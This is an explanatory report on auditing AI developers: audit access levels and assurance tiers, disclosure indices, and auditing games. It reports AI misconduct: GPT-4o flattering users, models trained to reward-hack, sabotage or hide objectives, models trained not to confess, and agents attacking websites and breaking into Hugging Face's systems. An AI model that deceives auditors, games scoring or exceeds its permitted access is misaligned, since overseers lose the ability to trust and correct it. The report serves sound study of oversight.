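# Independent audits, open-weight checkpoints and pre-release safety tests as checks on developer-controlled AI

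## What developers control and what outsiders cannot see

Independent audits, published model weights and required safety tests are three proposed checks on the companies that build artificial intelligence. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text, computer code and other output in response to requests. Hundreds of millions of people use them through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A model's developer, the company that trains it and decides on its release, chooses the training material, runs most of the tests, writes up the results and picks the release date. People outside the company mostly know only what it tells them about these steps.

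### How a model reaches the public

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. The weights start as random values. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the final weights are also a checkpoint. The full series of checkpoints records how the model changed during training. Normally only the developer has access to this series, the exact mix of training text, and the abandoned runs that came before the successful one.

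After this first stage, the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Later training shapes its behaviour, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that training in unusually plain terms. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and the training program makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. How much each signal counts strongly affects how the final model behaves. OpenAI names several of the signals but gives no figures for how much each one counts.

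Before launching a model, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. In early 2025, OpenAI's evaluations included automated test sets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests and a trial on a small share of users. OpenAI also decided which results could stop a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress.

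Users interact with the deployed system, which is the model plus everything the company adds to it. The developer places a system prompt, a standing instruction in ordinary language, ahead of the user's words, and also adds filters. In an October 2024 plan still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers that score requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and looser or tighter safeguards for different groups of customers. The system may also include tools such as web search, and routing, which sends a request to one model or another. All of this usually runs on the company's servers. The user sends text and gets text back, and the company can replace any part of the system between messages.

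Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone can download their weights, and then whoever hosts the model writes the system prompt.

### Three changes that outsiders could not check

The system prompt is the quickest part to change. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on the social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about baseball or video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, and Grok replied about the same subject. The answers were so alike that she concluded someone had hard-coded them. xAI confirmed an "unauthorized modification" nearly two days after the change. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age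 of adversarial AI*, the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and did not say who was responsible.

xAI promised to review prompt changes properly and to publish Grok's prompts. It did start publishing them, which put it ahead of some larger rivals. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded no disclosure of system prompts by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. DeepSeek and Meta, which released their weights, did not disclose the prompts on their own hosted services either. In its November edition the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regular publication and still found nothing from Google DeepMind or Meta. But a published prompt is only as good as the match with the one in use. When Grok produced antisemitic posts that summer, xAI blamed a prompt containing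 a line that, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out, appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

A change made in training is harder to trace from outside. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It did not announce the update because it expected the difference to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and, as OpenAI later described it, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

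OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together made the model too flattering. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The automated tests had looked fine and the trial users had liked the model. Some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own Spec has a section against sycophancy. Fortune also reported that a hacker had compared what he claimed were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and had found wording that might explain the flattery. OpenAI's account may well be right, but nobody outside the company could confirm it, because it places the main cause in reward signals that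 outsiders could not inspect.

Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. It used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason, arguing that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive quoted by Semafor said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, because evaluations often could not settle whether a model had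 crossed one.

Some of the pledge survives in conditional form. Anthropic still pledges to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case for as long as it believes it has a significant lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Outside these cases it is no longer obliged to pause, though Version 3.1, of April 2026, makes explicit that it may still do so whenever it thinks fit.

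How much was lost is debatable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge had a footnote that, from the second version on, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and came to prefer an honest revision to a promise it would not keep. They also worry that other companies will take the change as permission to do less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their own pause pledges. Anthropic published both versions of its policy, so anyone could see what had changed. But outsiders had no say in the change, because Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes and its board approves them.

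### How much companies disclose

Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measurement of developer transparency, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle.

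The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall may have occurred because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies for 2025, but some of it reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the finished models and what effects that use has. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the o3 and o4-mini models item by item. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 indicators, which cover data and compute, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. The requirements were not strict. A figure rounded to one significant digit would have earned the point for data size.

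Companies are more open about evaluations. Most publish results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the test. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests, which matters because a model may have already seen the answers. Releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 on the Index. The Index measures how much a company discloses and does not test whether the disclosures are true.

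### Four questions an outsider may ask

Calls for more openness tend to run together several things that need different evidence.

Capability is what a model can do, such as help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Testers measure it by trying to elicit the model's strongest performance. Disposition is what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it, such as flatter its users. For a few days in April 2025, GPT-4o too often failed to give frank answers, although it was able to. A test of that ability would therefore have missed the problem.

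Practice is whether the company does what it says. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under its own policy, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. The public knows of these lapses because the company reviewed itself and published the results. A company that didn't disclose such lapses would have appeared to follow its policy more closely.

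Identity is whether the system in use is the one somebody examined. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. A company can also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save money, or edit the system prompt overnight. Wan and colleagues have indicators for a change log, quantization and the default system prompt. If a company discloses none of these, outsiders can't tell whether the system in use is the one that was tested, however good the test results are.

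To compare the remedies, suppose a developer trains an assistant to favour the developer's interests in one in a thousand of the answers where the company has something at stake, such as a product recommendation or a summary of a lawsuit against it. The motive is plausible. In February 2025 Grok was under instructions to censor criticism of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, xAI's owner. An xAI co-founder attributed the instructions to an employee acting without approval. Those instructions were crude and were written in a prompt, whereas the hypothetical assistant's slant is in its weights and rarely appears.

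If 1 in 1,000 relevant answers is slanted, at random, a tester who asks *n* relevant questions has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of getting at least one slanted answer. The chance is about 10% for 100 questions and 63% for 1,000, and reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000. The tester also has to recognise the answer as slanted, and a single one looks much like an ordinary mistake. Yet if 500 million of the company's users each asked one relevant question a week, about 500,000 of them would get a slanted answer each week.

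### The three proposed responses

In an independent audit, outsiders use non-public information to check whether a developer's claims are true or its practices meet a stated standard. Auditors might test the model, read training records or interview staff. Their access to the model ranges from the ordinary chat window to the weights.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, perhaps along with earlier checkpoints, training data and code. Researchers can then run their own tests and study the model's internals without asking permission, using a copy that the developer cannot later change.

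The legal route starts from a safety-testing standard, a written rule on which models must be tested, for what, how and by whom, and what result they need to pass. A government can also make the standard a release requirement, so that a developer may not offer a model to the public until it passes.

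## What counts as an independent audit

Every independent audit starts with a claim to check or a standard to apply. In the case of Anthropic's late round of evaluations, the claim would be that Anthropic runs its evaluations on the schedule in its own policy. The evidence is a set of dated test records that only the company holds, so the auditor needs permission to see them. The auditor might compare every date with the schedule, or check a random sample if there are too many. The auditor then reports a conclusion, perhaps that one round was late, to people who can't see the records, such as customers, insurers and officials.

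*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for audits of this kind. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework" (Fortune, 2026). According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an auditor itself.

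Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean that an auditor confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power was used in training. They also want auditors to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Their proposal covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, and it mostly leaves open-weight models aside.

Verification alone would not be enough, because a company can make claims too weak to be worth checking. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer "thought about safety before deploying this system" without anyone learning anything. Standards would close that gap, but few exist. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing these systems, and that existing laws generally require a company to have some safety policy but specify little about its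 content. For now, an auditor would largely be holding a company to its own promises, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February 2026.

Under this proposal, an independent auditor is a third party with no direct financial stake in the company. A company's internal audit department doesn't qualify, even if it works separately from the product teams. Independence is harder to protect when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

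The auditor's report should state what the audit covered, what it left out and why, how much confidence the conclusions deserve, the reasoning behind them and what the company should fix. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The report doesn't force a company to change anything, so a bad finding matters only if a board, a customer, an insurer or a court acts on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

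### Evaluations, red-teaming, certificates and inspections

People use the word "audit" loosely. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise by working with an evaluator, without ever being audited. That month, California's governor asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

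A developer's own evaluation is not independent, because the staff who run it work for the company that wants to release the model. The evaluation can still be technically excellent, and those staff usually know the model better than any outsider.

Red-teaming is an attempt by paid experts or volunteers to provoke failures in a model. Getting the model to produce something dangerous proves that it can happen, but failing to do so proves much less, because the result depends heavily on the tester's skill and time. Red-teamers also don't have to examine any of the company's claims. An auditor may well use red-teaming alongside records and interviews.

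A developer may also commission or invite outsiders to evaluate one model before release. The testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 included Microsoft's red team and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reported that no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks. Such testers can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but they don't usually learn whether the company trained it as described or whether managers followed the company's rules when they approved the launch.

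METR is a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of models separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues count one of these reviews, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first true audits, though at the lowest level of assurance. For that review, METR had a claim to check and could see some of the reasoning behind it.

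A certificate states that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The issuer may base it on an audit, but a reader who sees only the certificate learns the result without the reasoning. A certificate can also become out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI certificates lapse automatically, or be reviewed again, when the company makes a material change to the system.

Government inspectors can have legal power to demand entry and punish refusal, which private auditors lack, but the British and American institutes have so far tested models by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power of oversight. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum requirements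 and penalise negligent auditors.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor's access to a model partly determines what the auditor can conclude about it. With black-box access, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's internals, such as the scores it gives each possible next word (logits) or some of the numbers it computes while producing an answer (activations). With white-box access, the auditor can see all the weights and internal states, and can normally train the model further to see how it changes.

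Even black-box access can go well beyond what an ordinary user has. The developer may let the evaluator query several checkpoints, switch off the filters, or use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only version is useful for testing what the model can do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

The boundaries between the three kinds of access are not quite settled. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat seeing this reasoning as compatible with black-box access. Brundage and colleagues list both the reasoning and logits under grey-box access in their glossary, but under black-box access in their description of the lowest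 assurance level. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could see.

Besides access to the model, an evaluator needs time and information about the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues treat these as three separate matters. An evaluator with full access to the weights for four days may learn less than one with access only to logits for two months. Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

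Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They wrote the levels to specify the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't define. The levels describe what a developer hands over, but how much to trust the resulting conclusion also depends on what the evaluator does with that access.

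Developers worry that deeper access could leak weights or trade secrets, and auditors worry that developers will see the test questions and train for them. AVERI tried a solution to both problems on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the weights and the encrypted questions were loaded into a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of Google's hardware, running code that both sides had approved. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, such enclaves had been used only to test small models not in commercial use, so this was progress on confidentiality. But AVERI tested only one model's behaviour, and the arrangement would not give an auditor any information about the company's other models or how it makes decisions.

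### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. Each level gives auditors all the access they have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What auditors can detect | What they cannot rule out | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
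|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus logits and chains of thought; filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review; a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
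| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff across departments | Repeating some of the developer's own evaluations; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance by the model; comparing audited and deployed models | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment |
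| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing accounts; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
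| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; short-notice access to buildings and staff | Hardware checks; several separate audit teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They modelled AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties, with possible agreements between the United States and China in mind.

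The dates for the upper levels are closer to targets than forecasts, because they depend on investment starting soon and on techniques that do not yet work at the necessary scale. AAL-2 is likely to be reached sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluation organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they could get checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with the responsible researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. In several respects, this is at least as much access as AAL-2 requires. But each organisation has its own assignment, and none that ITPro describes is a review of OpenAI as a whole.

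### Why mistakes are easier to catch than deception

A careless company doesn't know about its mistakes, so it doesn't hide them from an auditor. Suppose staff skipped a required safety check in one out of ten release decisions, and an auditor examines 20 decision records picked at random from a long list. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If somebody removed all the faulty records before handing over the list, the chance is zero, however many records the auditor examines.

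At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the next level up, they gather their own evidence but still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company's list is complete, and much of the extra cost of AAL-3 and AAL-4 comes from checking this. One tool is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company has with the jobs it says it ran. A large training run left off the list would show up as unexplained use. Switching off a safety feature or carrying the weights out on a USB stick leaves much less of a trace, so Brundage and colleagues also want rewards for employees who report what the company left out.

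The assistant that slants one answer in a thousand towards its developer's interests is hard to catch for the same reason. If the slant came from an accident, such as a badly chosen reward signal, AAL-2 auditors might trace it in the samples of training data and logs. A developer that added it deliberately would keep the relevant files out of those samples. An AAL-1 auditor could find slanted answers by asking enough relevant questions, but the standard tests at that level check for things like help with cyberattacks. Under the proposal, auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence, and a slant that the developer wants doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories. An auditor would have the clearest reason to look for one if the company had claimed that its assistant was impartial.

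Readers may well miss these limits. The public tends to think a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less, a difference known as the "expectations gap". In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies that gave top marks to bundles of bad loans before the 2008 crash. His main complaint is about who paid the agencies, but investors also trusted the ratings, and readers of any audit could be similarly misled if they see a pass and skip the statement of what the auditor checked.

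### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor who makes no errors can still mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and treating the result as if it described the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

An auditor may examine only the developer's best-behaved system, a problem called portfolio blindness. A large developer has many models, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Its safety staff have usually worked most on the flagship, so the flagship is a poor guide to the others.

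Configuration drift occurs when the company changes the system after the audit, for instance by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool, even if the weights stay the same. An accurate report on Grok's behaviour on 13 May 2025 would have been out of date the next morning because its prompt changed overnight. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly and yearly or half-yearly reviews of those that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors would also have to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company serves.

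Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but still contribute to the same harm inside a program that splits the job into many small steps and gives the model tools. The paper calls this non-compositional safety, and it can also make a system safer than its parts. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, so an auditor who tested only the model would overstate the danger the company poses.

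The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well, with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its laboratory networks or stored weights exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect there are more cases.

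The paper proposes auditing the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making, which is a lot to ask of an auditor. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models for developers and could get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But the four errors don't depend on anyone's motives, and readers can check the reasoning behind each.

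### A sound flagship and a riskier model inside

Suppose auditors spend three weeks on a company's flagship model and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They do the work well, and the statement is true. Meanwhile, the company's engineers are using a stronger, unreleased model that can read and change the company's code. This model has fewer safeguards because safeguards get in the way of research.

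An audit of the flagship alone is enough for a business deciding whether to buy that model. It isn't enough for an official to judge whether the company is a danger to others, although the official might easily think it is. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026 AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking ability, so the agents harmed outsiders without being publicly released. That makes it hard for the company to argue that a model nobody outside can use poses no risk to the public.

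An AAL-1 auditor would probably never hear of the internal model, since the audit covers only one system and the decisions around it. An AAL-2 auditor interviews staff in several departments and sees some records of computing use, so they would have a good chance of finding a model the company had forgotten to mention, but could miss one that managers had decided to hide. Only an AAL-3 auditor has the right to examine every model and access to the accounts needed to notice that a large one is missing.

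The auditor could partly remedy this with less work by asking management for a signed list of every model the company is running, released or not, that is more capable than the audited one or has fewer safeguards. Written statements by management are already part of an AAL-1 audit. The list should be based on capability and safeguards because nobody may yet have assessed the newest model's risk. The auditor could then publish how many of the listed models the audit did not cover. A dishonest company could still omit a model, but it would have to make a specific false statement in writing, and a whistleblower or a court could later hold it to that statement.

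### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower view

The large developers have set out their own view of the role of outside assessors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) expressly leaves out "broader AI auditing practices" and checks of legal compliance. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to July 2026, lists no later report on the subject.

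The Forum sees three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its safety conclusions follow from the evidence. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Assessors can also test how robust the conclusions are with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Finally, they can supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

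The work the Forum describes overlaps a good deal with AAL-1. Both the Forum and Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessment complements a company's internal safety work and does not replace it. They disagree mainly about who sets the terms. In the Forum's report, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they expect to be most useful, and give them "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and weights. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose the methods, widen the inquiry if something looks wrong, and count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. The Forum would let sufficiently independent employees carry out some of the open-ended assessments, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider any employee independent enough.

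The Forum has practical reasons for caution. Qualified assessors are scarce, repeating large tests is expensive, and every extra person with access raises the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security and staffing problems with controls that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated contact for the evaluators. Even so, it takes more to convince someone who doesn't trust the developer than to improve the developer's own tests. An assessor who sees only what the company selects can find errors in that material but can't tell an outsider what the company left out.

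The access OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 goes beyond the Forum's text by including training data, which the Forum had listed as something to protect. OpenAI made the agreements after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It described the agreements as partly a way to meet its White House commitments.

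## What auditors can find with different kinds of access

When an audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed a fault. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss faults by planting some themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave badly in some hidden way, and a second team looks for the fault without being told what it is.

### The hidden-objective game

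Later auditing games mostly follow the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to aim for reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of giving good answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, could recover the aim.

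Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a success rate, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The agent could chat with the suspect model, search its training data and examine its internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs and tended to stick with an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

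Deeper access clearly helped in this game, because the tools for examining internals and searching the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too favourable. A different Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, though a person still had to review the many worrying transcripts it produced.

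### Fifty-six models with known faults

AuditBench tests auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in foreign policy, appear only on certain subjects. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that display it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

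The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right. This rule is generous, because a human auditor with one correct suspicion out of ten would still have a lot of work to do.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
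|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
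| Results from Petri, Anthropic's program for automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text input and output, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window, so an auditor would have to ask the developer for them.

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than without them. A model's training mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest,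 where no tool added more than 2.1 points to chat alone.

White-box tools helped a great deal in some cases. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditing agent detected this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a second model that describes internal activity in words. Two of the black-box tools with a helper did slightly better, at 15. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, likewise reports that activation oracles have not yet given auditing agents clear gains.

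### When the evidence doesn't lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues. Some tools that passed this check still failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. It never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. At other times the tool gave misleading results. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

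The agent also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this change, but the agent reported sycophancy instead.

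People can also miss evidence if they read only the summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three of them sabotaged Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to examine them, and classified all five models correctly.

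Petri flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but summarising and averaging thousands of transcripts obscured them, so its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit report should therefore state how much of the raw material a person read, as well as what the auditor could see.

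This test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, or to behave well whenever they recognised a test. It was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the comparison had been with a released model, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

### The case against black-box audits

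In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published two years before AuditBench, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Few experiments like AuditBench's existed then, so they relied largely on reasoning and on research into narrower problems. Some of their premises have held up better than others.

The first premise, which still holds as a point of logic, is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of questions can show that the model has no faults.

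Casper and colleagues hoped that examining a model's internals could supply the missing evidence that it lacks a particular flaw. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have little basis for pandering. But a model might well register users' politics and still answer everyone alike, and this test couldn't clear it. None of the auditing games described here cleared a model in this way.

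They also argued that a model's explanations of its own decisions are unreliable. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in 163 models that answer medical questions, and had an agent look for them. With black-box access, the agent did best on the models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). Reading a model's reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but a model that never mentions its bias can easily pass a black-box audit.

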